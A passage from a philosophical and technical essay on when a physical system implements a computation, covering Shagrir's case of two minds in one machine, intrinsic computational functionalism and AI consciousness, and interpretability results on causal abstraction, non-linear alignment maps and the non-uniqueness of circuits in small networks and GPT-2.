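Chalmers had already accepted in 1996 that one piece of matter can be associated with more than one mind. His example was a powerful future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once. He didn't find this very troubling, but he denies that such systems are common, because he thinks an arbitrary object has almost no chance of implementing even one automaton complex enough for a mind. Shagrir agrees with him about that.

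Two programs on one computer normally use different memory cells or take turns on the processor, so an engineer can stop one and leave the other running. But in Shagrir's system both minds use every gate at every moment, so nobody could switch off one without the other.

Shagrir draws three difficulties from his case, one of which is epistemological. The additional minds would be deluded, because their beliefs would match nothing around them, and epiphenomenal, with no effect on what the body does. If the muscles respond only to high voltages, for example, the automaton for which medium voltage also counts as 1 might enter the state of deciding to wave while the arm hangs still. If such minds are possible, it is hard to see how any of us could rule out being one.

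A defender of the thesis can answer that this is no worse than the worry about being a brain in a vat. A sceptical possibility gives us little reason to doubt our beliefs unless we also have reason to think it common, and Shagrir allows that most systems may implement only one automaton of a given complexity. The second mind may also have effects, because the high voltages that move the arm are among its states. But the arm's movement depends on the difference between high and medium voltages, which the second automaton does not distinguish.

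Two minds in one brain also raise a difficulty about supervenience, the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. They don't strictly violate it, since an exact physical copy of the brain would have the same two minds. In the companion paper, Shagrir asks whether supervenience still amounts to dependence. The brain's physical state is supposed to explain why someone sees red, but here the same state goes with both an experience of red and an experience of blue. Chalmers could reply that each experience depends on a different grouping of the voltages, which seems a good answer if groupings are real enough for experiences to depend on them.

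The remaining difficulty concerns Chalmers's claim that the thesis helps provide the conceptual foundations for the computational study of the mind. Cognitive scientists look for the structure that explains what a person perceives and does, and on Shagrir's account they ignore other structures in the same brain. If some of those structures are also minds, cognitive science leaves out much of what the thesis counts as mental. This difficulty is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how many such brains exist.

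The problem may not come from computation, however. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that if minds supervene on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, then a typical human brain has many minds at once. The evidence includes patients who still function, though with impairments, after losing the use of one cerebral hemisphere. If the remaining hemisphere has a mind because of its intrinsic properties, it presumably had one before the operation, when it was part of a whole brain. A biologist who rejects computational theories of mind but thinks the right tissue is sufficient for a mind would face the same question.

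### Keeping the number of minds down

The obvious way to restore a single mind is to attach minds only to maximal automata. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because a person would lose her mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two. His objection assumes that the richer automaton isn't a MIND. One could reply that it is, since it includes everything the simpler one does. But this reply doesn't settle whether the single remaining mind sees red or blue in the case of the two balls.

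One could instead restrict the inputs and outputs. If a mind required particular physical outputs, such as contractions of biological muscle, a robot with metal arms could not have the same kind of mind as a human, which defeats the purpose of a thesis about structure. If the outputs only have to play a certain functional role, the problem of the graded arm returns, because we can group its movements in more than one way.

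Piccinini's appeal to the task looks more promising. It concerns what systems compute, not what has a mind, but Shagrir sees two ways of applying it to minds. The first holds that the automaton alone isn't sufficient for a mind, because its connections to external events matter too. Shagrir thinks this position is viable but points out that it gives up the sufficiency thesis. The second treats the external events as part of the automaton. The construction can then be extended to include the environment, and the larger system performs two tasks at once.

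Giving up the thesis in this way has odd results. Two physically identical brains could control different muscles, one set contracting only on a high voltage and the other also on a medium one. If only the structure that the task uses can give rise to a mind, and only one of the two structures is a MIND, then only one of the brains has a mind. A surgeon could end someone's mental life by replacing the muscles, without touching the brain. Many philosophers accept that what a belief is about can depend on the believer's surroundings, but far fewer would accept that whether someone is in pain can depend on them too.

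Both views have unwelcome results. If every implemented structure counts, one brain may have several minds, but if only the structure used by the task counts, whether a brain has a mind can depend on what it is connected to.

Shagrir's distinction between implementing an automaton and computing suggests a partial solution. One can say that anything that implements a MIND has a mind, whether or not the MIND is what the system computes in its present context. The dispute over computational individuation would then no longer bear on who has a mind. Even someone who thinks that the muscles determine what the brain computes could say that they make no difference to whether the person exists. Chalmers could accept this with little change to his view, because his thesis already concerns what a system implements.

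But it doesn't reduce the number of minds, since both automata in Shagrir's system are implemented in exactly the same sense. It also makes the difficulty about science worse, because psychologists would classify brains by the computations that explain behaviour, whereas the minds a brain has would depend on the computations it implements. The thesis would then no longer be about the computations that psychologists study.

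### Causal organisation without labels

Two papers from 2026 try to identify the structures a system has independently of any observer. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, argue that if consciousness is computational, it depends on structures that a system has because of its own causal organisation. They propose two necessary conditions. The relevant property must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables, as a triangle's angles stay the same when we swap the axes of the graph. The variables must also constrain one another in a way that an experimenter can detect by changing one of them.

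A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, meets the first condition but not the second, because it has only one relevant variable. A lookup table that stores a network's answers also fails the second, because interfering with its internal states doesn't have the effects that the same interference would have in the network.

Ma and Kanai reply to Searle and others by separating several choices scientists make in describing a system. Calling a voltage "1" is arbitrary, and no experiment could show that it is wrong. Scientists also choose the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions they will consider, but experiments can count against these choices because they lead to predictions about the effects of intervening. Ma and Kanai hold that once these choices are fixed, the system's own dynamics determine the right grain, or level of detail, at which to describe it, given a criterion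 for selecting one.

This view handles the two-voltage gate well, because AND and OR differ there only in their labels and so count as the same structure. The three-level gate P is a harder case. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) require that a grouping of states correspond to real causal differences in the system, and that the current group and the input together determine the next group. P responds to the differences between high and medium and between medium and low, so both of its two-valued groupings appear to qualify.

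One criterion that Ma and Kanai mention for choosing a grain is effective information. It measures how much the input tells us about what the system does next, when an experimenter sets all the possible inputs equally often. For a gate without noise, this equals the entropy of the output, which we can calculate for P:

| Grouping of P's levels | Function | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| all three apart | three-valued | 0.99 bits |
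| medium with low | AND | 0.81 bits |
| medium with high | OR | 0.81 bits |
| high with low | none | not defined |

The criterion selects the three-valued automaton and ranks AND and OR equally. Anyone who adopts it has a principled reason to prefer the maximal automaton in this case, which weakens Shagrir's complaint that the preference is ad hoc. They would still have to accept its consequence for people with three-level neurons. In noisy systems the criterion can favour a coarser description, so it doesn't always select the maximal automaton.

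Kanai and Ma don't commit to this or any other criterion. They say that a system can have several intrinsic groupings at different grains, and they call the choice between them an open problem. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's power to cause effects on itself, and it postulates that only the grain at which this power is most integrated can be conscious. Kanai and Ma don't adopt this postulate, and they leave open that one system might be conscious at more than one grain. On their view, then, what a system computes doesn't depend on arbitrary labels, but Shagrir's two minds aren't ruled out.

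In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine, Olympia, to ask why equipment that stays idle during an experience should matter to whether the experience occurs. Implementing a computation seems to require such equipment, because implementation depends on what would have happened with other inputs. Kanai and Ma answer that a component belongs to the relevant structure only if it helps to produce the system's present state. This criterion excludes idle backup equipment, but it can't exclude Shagrir's second automaton, whose states consist of the same active voltages as those of the first.

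Kanai and Ma also distinguish systems that produce the same outputs in different ways. In their example, two registers, x and y, each hold one bit. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes the XOR of the old x and the input. For any fixed number of steps, an engineer can build a second circuit that gives the same outputs without feedback, using separate parts for each step. Holding y at 0 means fixing one register in the first machine but a different part for every step in the second. On their account, the two machines have different internal structures, although no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

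Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, doubt that appeals to mechanism can make computation observer-independent. They argue that when two physically different systems perform the same computation, they share an abstract type. Requiring a suitable mechanism narrows the type but doesn't make it concrete, and someone still has to decide which states and boundaries to use. They think consciousness depends instead on metabolism and an organism's investment in its own survival.

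This objection seems partly right, because nothing in Gate P favours one threshold over the other. But both thresholds mark real differences in how the gate responds, so it has more than one structure, and an observer who chooses between them doesn't invent either. Ma and Kanai need a further argument only if they want there to be exactly one structure.

They also leave open which structures matter for consciousness, whether digital hardware can have them, and whether facts about a system's environment help determine what it computes. The task-relative view depends on the answer to the last question.

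### Which structure in an AI model would be the candidate

On the sufficiency thesis, any structure that a running chatbot implements is a candidate for consciousness, including one that plays no part in choosing its words. People who ask whether a chatbot is conscious are usually asking about whatever produces its side of the conversation.

This affects how much we can learn from a chatbot's statements about itself. If only the computation used in the conversation could be conscious, its statements would at least be produced by the computation in question, though they might still be false. If other structures could be conscious too, neither a report of contentment nor silence would be evidence about them. Ma and Kanai advise people who debate AI welfare not to treat verbal reports as sufficient on their own, and to ask whether the reports are connected to the relevant kind of internal organisation.

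Ma and Kanai apply their conditions to a standard chatbot built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Its activations are transient, and what persists is mainly in the text of the conversation, in external memory or in the weights. They conclude that the chatbot lacks the required organisation from one session to the next, however complex its processing within a session. This conclusion covers only one timescale and one common design, and they don't claim that any present digital system has the right organisation, or that none could.

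The level of description also matters. Some proponents of integrated information theory conclude from the causal powers of a computer's hardware that the computer could simulate a conscious system perfectly without being conscious. Kanai and Ma object that treating hardware components as the basic units is a choice made from outside the system, and that the system's own organisation might lie at a coarser level. The candidate for consciousness could then be the chip, the model running on it or some structure inside the model, and more than one of these might qualify.

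Moral status adds the problem of how to count subjects. Kanai and Ma hold that two separate machines with the same conscious structure would be two instances of it, much as two similar brains are not one person. It is less clear how to count two structures in one machine. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) describes a related puzzle, the slicing problem, in which dividing one computation into several seems to yield several conscious experiences. If such experiences could be pleasant or painful, we could not determine how many subjects' interests were at stake by counting machines.

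None of these arguments gives a reason to think that today's language models contain extra minds. Shagrir's system takes deliberate engineering and a lot of effort to build, and nobody has shown that training produces anything like it.

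## Proofs about which algorithms a neural network implements

Shagrir chose the voltage levels of his gates so that one machine would implement two automata, whereas the internal steps of a neural network result from training. Engineers can read every weight and activation in a network and still not know which algorithm it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, so they need a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Many use causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents it as a precise version of Chalmers's idea that implementing a computation means mirroring its causal structure.

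### Intervening and translating

A causal model consists of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if the objects within each pair match or if they differ in both pairs. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and for a diamond and a circle followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. It is "no" for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one.

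The circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. Each of these three variables is 0 if its condition is not met.

An intervention holds a variable at a chosen value, overriding its rule, and leaves the other rules in place. For example, with the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. If we hold B₁ at 1, C becomes 1, even though the first two inputs still differ.

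Geiger, Harding and Icard then describe a small network that does the same task. It has four inputs, X₁ to X₄, one output, Y, and between them two layers of four hidden units. Every unit outputs 0 if its weighted sum is negative. The first hidden layer computes

H₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂) and H₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)

H₃ = max(0, X₃ − X₄) and H₄ = max(0, X₄ − X₃)

When the first pair matches, H₁ and H₂ are both 0, and when it differs, one of them is 1. We can therefore group H₁ with H₂ and translate the group into B₁, which is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they are not. H₃ and H₄ give B₂ in the same way. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. If a is the sum of H₁ and H₂, and b is the sum of H₃ and H₄, the rest of the network computes

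Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The term with 0.99 must be negative, or the network's output would be wrong when both pairs differ. Y is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so we translate Y = 0 as C = 1.

To test whether the network implements the circuit, we compare two routes to a result. The inputs are again 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Route | First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
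| Intervene, then translate | hold H₁ and H₂ at 0, which changes Y from 0.01 to 0 | translate Y = 0 | C = 1 |
| Translate, then intervene | translate the network's state as B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1 | hold B₁ at 1 | C = 1 |

The general condition is

τ(network under intervention i) = circuit under intervention ω(i)

where τ translates the network's states into the circuit's states, and ω translates interventions. If the condition holds for every intervention that ω covers, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. In this example, the translation covers only activations that some input produces. If we forced H₁ and H₂ both to 5, they would be equal, but Y would be 0.1 and the two routes would disagree.

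### Rotating before grouping

In this hand-made network, each variable of the circuit has its own units. Training rarely produces such a tidy division, because one unit often carries information about several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND using two hidden units:

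H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The simplest algorithm for the task stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, and then combines them.

Suppose we match H₁ with V₁ and H₂ with V₂. We run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but replace H₁ with the value it has when both inputs are 1, which is 0.60. The sum is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". In the algorithm, the same replacement makes both variables true, so the output should be "true". So the match fails, although the network never makes a mistake in ordinary use.

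The failure comes from the choice of axes, because the weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden values back, the new coordinates equal x₁ and x₂, and every such replacement has the right effect.

An interchange intervention replaces a value in one run with a value from a run on another input. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. An alignment map is the function, such as the rotation by 20 degrees, that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates before they are grouped. It has to be reversible so that an experimenter can change one coordinate and convert the result back into activations.

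Geiger, Wu and colleagues find rotations by training the map while keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers then score the map on interventions not used to train it, as in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). In a network trained on the task with two pairs, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a rotation that gave 100% accuracy for an algorithm like the circuit above, although they had found no perfect match between the circuit's variables and groups of individual units.

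A variable can get a perfect score even if the network does not store it. In another experiment, a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", scored 100%, but closer inspection showed that the network was storing the identities of the two words side by side, not the relation between them. In the task with two pairs, by contrast, attempts to break the variables down into separate representations of the objects failed.

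A rotation is a bijective translation, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as a one-to-one recoding of a system's states. The recoded model is an equivalent description of the same causal system. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if, after some permitted translation, we can group its variables into the algorithm's variables so that the condition on interventions holds. They deliberately leave open which translations to permit.

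### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what follows if researchers may use any reversible alignment map. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as one could list all finite texts.
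2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some pattern of activations in that layer would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to have a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

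The theorem covers interventions that use values from runs on other inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test.

Most of the assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a standard transformer language model satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 before training. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to one of their small trained networks and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be unable to make certain words the most likely, but it seems to hold in practice.

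The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. In each layer, the map gives every pattern of activations a new set of coordinates, and each coordinate alone identifies the pattern. Any one coordinate therefore determines the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have at that point. We can say that the first coordinate stands for B₁ and the second for B₂, or that they stand for the variables of some other algorithm.

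Interventions need an extra step. Suppose an experimenter takes the first coordinate from one input and leaves the other coordinates as they were for a different input. If no input produces this combination, we are free to map it back to any activations from which the rest of the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because very small changes in the activations don't alter the answer, there are enough of them for each combination to have its own.

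A map of this kind performs the algorithm's computation itself. Wolpert and Korbel would exclude it, since they require the system to do the computing, rather than the encoding and decoding.

The theorem also closely resembles Chalmers's result about devices with a dial and a memory of their inputs. The fifth assumption ensures the right outputs, and the second makes the activations a record of the input. Dividing states into components, as Chalmers did, is not enough to avoid the theorem, because the algorithms it covers already have variables as components.

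Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, and think it plausibly applies to all earlier causal accounts of implementation. It is narrower than Putnam's in one respect, because it concerns only algorithms for the task that the network already solves. It also doesn't quite apply to Chalmers's account, which requires each component to occupy a separate region of the physical system. The theorem's coordinates don't meet this requirement, because each can depend on a whole layer. But neither do the coordinates that Geiger, Wu and colleagues found by rotation, so anyone who uses this requirement to avoid the theorem's conclusion would also have to deny that the network in that study implements the circuit for comparing pairs.

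### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and measured their interchange-intervention accuracy. Their linear maps were essentially rotations. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which can bend and stretch the space of activations as well as rotate it.

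The networks for the task with two pairs had three hidden layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy in the trained networks fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, however, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy in untrained, randomly initialised networks, where guessing would give about 50%.

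The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family on identifying indirect objects. A typical text introduces Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm records in its one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name.

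Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The largest model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps, but one non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including the start.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Most likely, the map has learned to solve the task in place of the network. In the tests on language models, every run includes an intervention, so the activations always pass through the map, which is trained to produce the right answer. The map can learn to do this from a random network's activations if they preserve enough information about the text.

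Another experiment supports this explanation. Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the largest model on texts with one set of names and tested them on texts with another. They then found no alignment for the randomly initialised model, even with complex maps. The trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and fairly high with a linear one. The alignment with the random model had apparently depended on particular names, whereas something in the trained model applied to names in general.

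Non-linear maps also could not align every algorithm in practice. One candidate algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object into an internal variable and does everything else in a single step. The maps scored only about 50% for it. Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it never exceeded 55%. The map was probably too small to store the enormous table that the proof describes.

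### Control and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the permissive definition of implementation and accept the theorem's consequence, rather than adding conditions to the definition. They hold that explaining something causally means knowing what would happen if one intervened. The theorem's map, however contrived, would give someone full control over the circuit's variables in the network. They could set B₁ at will, without disturbing B₂, and get exactly the effect that the circuit predicts.

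They test this position on a second circuit for comparing pairs, which has variables D₁ and D₂ in place of B₁ and B₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, so there is a one-to-one translation between the two circuits.

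The corresponding interventions are awkward. To match holding B₁ at 0 in the original circuit, we have to hold D₁ at 0 in the second and also change D₂'s rule so that it is 1 when the third and fourth inputs differ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that such a translation shows that two models agree under matching interventions, but not where the lower-level model represents each variable.

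Many people would deny that the second circuit really implements the first. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation, not implementation. If we cared only about one system, at one time, with a fixed list of inputs, they think there would be little more to ask for. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning, and our tasks rarely have exact boundaries.

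Their example is a child who succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the original circuit, she should be able to do the task with shapes and arrows, because she only needs to treat the arrows as values of A₃ and A₄. If she fails, the variable we took to represent sameness did so only in a limited range of cases. They report a comparable finding by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then better predict how the models would do on variants of a task. One task was to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

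This reply fits the experiment with new names well. The map for the random model gave complete control over familiar texts but failed on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect of a lookup table. But the reply leaves much of the problem unsolved, because two algorithms could each have a map that works on new inputs, and which of them explains more would then depend partly on what we wanted to predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this, and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

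### The case for linear maps

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and recent studies of language models still do. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses learned rotations to find how models keep track of pronouns. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses similar maps to argue that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition.

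One reason for the restriction to linear maps is that each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear map can extract a variable from one layer, the next layer can use that variable with little further computation. Linear maps also have less capacity to memorise. A rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store separate answers to a million interventions.

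The best evidence comes from networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues already knew. In their task, which uses three pairs of objects, the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair matches too. Algorithm 1 checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Algorithm 2 checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use Algorithm 1 and others to use Algorithm 2, and then tried to align each network with both algorithms.

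| Algorithm used in training | Linear map to Algorithm 1 | Linear map to Algorithm 2 | Non-linear map to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| Algorithm 2 | about 65% | about 100% | about 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, but the non-linear maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. The test favoured linear maps, though, because the training method assigned each variable to its own group of units, and a linear map can easily find variables stored that way. The experiment does not show how linear maps would do if a network stored the variables in a more complicated way.

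Some networks do store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a study by Csordás and colleagues of small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of an activation pattern encodes a symbol's identity, and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each its own coordinate. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

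What counts as linear isn't always obvious, though. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard cite it as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle, but it can't straighten the circle into a line.

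Linear maps can also learn part of a task themselves. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map's accuracy exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task. They also found that linear maps followed the largest language model's progress during training much more closely than non-linear maps did. They were inclined to take this as support for linear representation, but admitted that they could not justify this formally. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the relevant information is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they offer no principled way to weigh the two.

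Another way to avoid trivial matches is to fix a list of candidate algorithms beforehand and look for interventions that make their outputs differ. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. In the training images, the colour of the ink varied with the digit's numerical value, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When Khanzadeh and colleagues edited single digits so that shape and colour no longer matched, the networks departed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, as often as a system that used only colour would.

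More images of the original kind could not have revealed this. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. A certificate means that every remaining candidate agreed with the network on all edits up to a set size, so its reliability depends on the list of candidates. Some networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and certificates about interventions on that unit could be wrong without warning. Twenty further random interventions exposed 69% of these cases.

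### Consequences for the total and task-relative views

Suppose a total view counts every algorithm that a network implements under any reversible map. By the theorem, two sufficiently large networks that solve the task with three pairs both implement Algorithm 1, Algorithm 2 and every other algorithm for the task that fits inside them. The view then can't distinguish a network trained to use Algorithm 1 from one trained to use Algorithm 2. Apart from differences in size, it distinguishes networks only by their inputs and outputs, which is much less than a total view is meant to capture.

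Restricting the maps restores the distinction, but the restriction needs justification. The total view is supposed to describe what a system is regardless of anyone's purposes, so it can't allow only linear maps just because researchers find them useful. A better reason is that later layers can easily use linearly stored information, since this concerns the network itself. That reason would support allowing only the maps that the next layer can easily use, which may not always be linear.

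A total view could instead identify a network with its own units, weights and connections. This resembles the proposal about maximal automata, and the theorem doesn't undermine it because the view requires no alignment map. But the view revives the complaint that hardly any two systems would count as computationally the same. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights would almost always count as different, even if both compared the pairs in the same way. A defender could at least ignore the order of the units, since rearranging them together with their weights gives an equivalent description of the same causal system.

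The theorem raises a different problem for the task-relative view. We can use a task to choose between Shagrir's adder and his pair of OR-gates because their outputs differ, but Algorithms 1 and 2 always have the same output. If a task is an input-output capacity, it determines which function a network computes but not which algorithm it uses. Someone who holds the task-relative view can simply say that both networks compute the same thing.

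One could go further by following Shagrir's suggestion to look at what the internal states represent, but this could easily become circular. On the account that Geiger, Harding and Icard favour, what an internal state represents depends on its causal role, and hence on which algorithm the network implements. With unrestricted maps, the same activations would represent the variables of both Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2.

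One could also widen the task to include new inputs and further learning, in line with Geiger, Harding and Icard's standard for explanations. A network that uses Algorithm 1 might then perform differently from one that uses Algorithm 2, for instance if one adapted more quickly to a changed rule about the outer pairs. But the more untested behaviour the task includes, the more of the network's structure becomes relevant to it, and the harder it is to say how the task-relative view differs from the total one.

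## Experiments that count the explanations of a network

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues relies on alignment maps complicated enough to perform a network's computation themselves. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has only one explanation when the maps are simpler. They used networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one.

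### A small network that computes XOR

Méloux and colleagues first examined a small network that had learned XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. An explanation of how such a network works has to identify which part of it computes the output and what algorithm that part follows. Researchers can start by looking for either the part or the algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

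Starting with the part, they listed every circuit in the network, ran each one with everything else deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. An interpretation passes if one can divide each unit's activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1 so that every gate gives the right output for its inputs. The circuits averaged 535.8 passing interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

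Starting with the algorithm, the researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for units that could stand for the intermediate gates. They accepted only mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. After they left out redundant mappings, 159 remained, with at least one for each algorithm.

The totals include some explanations that differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second XOR network. Four are identical except for the output gate. That gate receives p, which is 1 when the network's inputs match, and q, which is 1 when they differ.

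| p | q | Occurs in normal use | not p | q | p implies q | q and not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four gates give the right answer in normal use, because p and q always have opposite values there. Their outputs differ only when p and q are equal. Chalmers's account of implementation requires the rules to hold in those cases too, so at most one of the four gates could satisfy it. An experimenter could look for that gate by forcing both units to 0 and then both to 1.

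Label-swapping also inflates the list of algorithms for this second network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fit it, but they form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which of a unit's values count as 1, the same ambiguity as in the two-voltage gate. For instance, a certain unit computes AND under one formula and the negation of AND under its partner. Counting each pair once leaves two algorithms. The longer one computes XOR and then checks that at least one input is 1, which is always true when XOR gives 1.

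The search also missed explanations in which several units together stand for one gate. So 45,543 is neither a reliable count of rival algorithms nor an upper limit on their number.

### More units and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units and several target gates. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network's components.

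Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The gates shared two inputs, and each had its own output. As the number of gates rose to four, the average number of explanations per gate fell significantly in both search directions. It did not change significantly beyond four gates.

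The likely reason is spare capacity. A network with many units can do one easy task in many places, and the parts that the task doesn't need can take almost any interpretation. Less of the network is free when the same few units have to compute four gates. This is encouraging for the idea that widening a network's task can narrow down its algorithm, but Méloux and colleagues compared different networks trained on different numbers of tasks. Supporting the task-relative view would take a result about one network that stays the same while its task widens.

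It is also unclear whether a large language model would have more or fewer valid explanations than these networks, since it has vastly more units but also performs vastly more tasks. The study's most realistic network distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, but Méloux and colleagues had given those layers only three units each so that they could count the circuits. They accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but say that someone would then have to show why. More training alone probably wouldn't eliminate it, since training reduced the number of algorithms only modestly in the small networks.

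### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for a second after finding a first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2, an early language model, using sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. They divided the model into about 32,500 connections between components and used training to select connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

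The first two circuits both got every answer right. They contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, though two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, and 11 had appeared in every circuit.

Those 11 connections could do the task with over 90% accuracy by themselves. Chen and colleagues reduced them to three connections that still reached 86.7%. When they banned all three, the search no longer found any circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the sentences into two groups, according to which of the two names came first, and treated each group as a separate task. They found accurate circuits for each group with the same three connections banned, so neither group required them.

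This is closer to the result that would support the task-relative view. The network's weights never changed, and the wider task ruled out circuits that would have been good enough for either half of it. But at least 20 circuits remained.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied smaller structures. The company Goodfire had reported that the model Qwen3-32B outputs "Scar" in response to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but "Simba" after an experimenter removes 18 particular units. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 units are needed or whether removing other units would have the same effect. Yavuz used groups of 12 units, each with only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and tested every subset.

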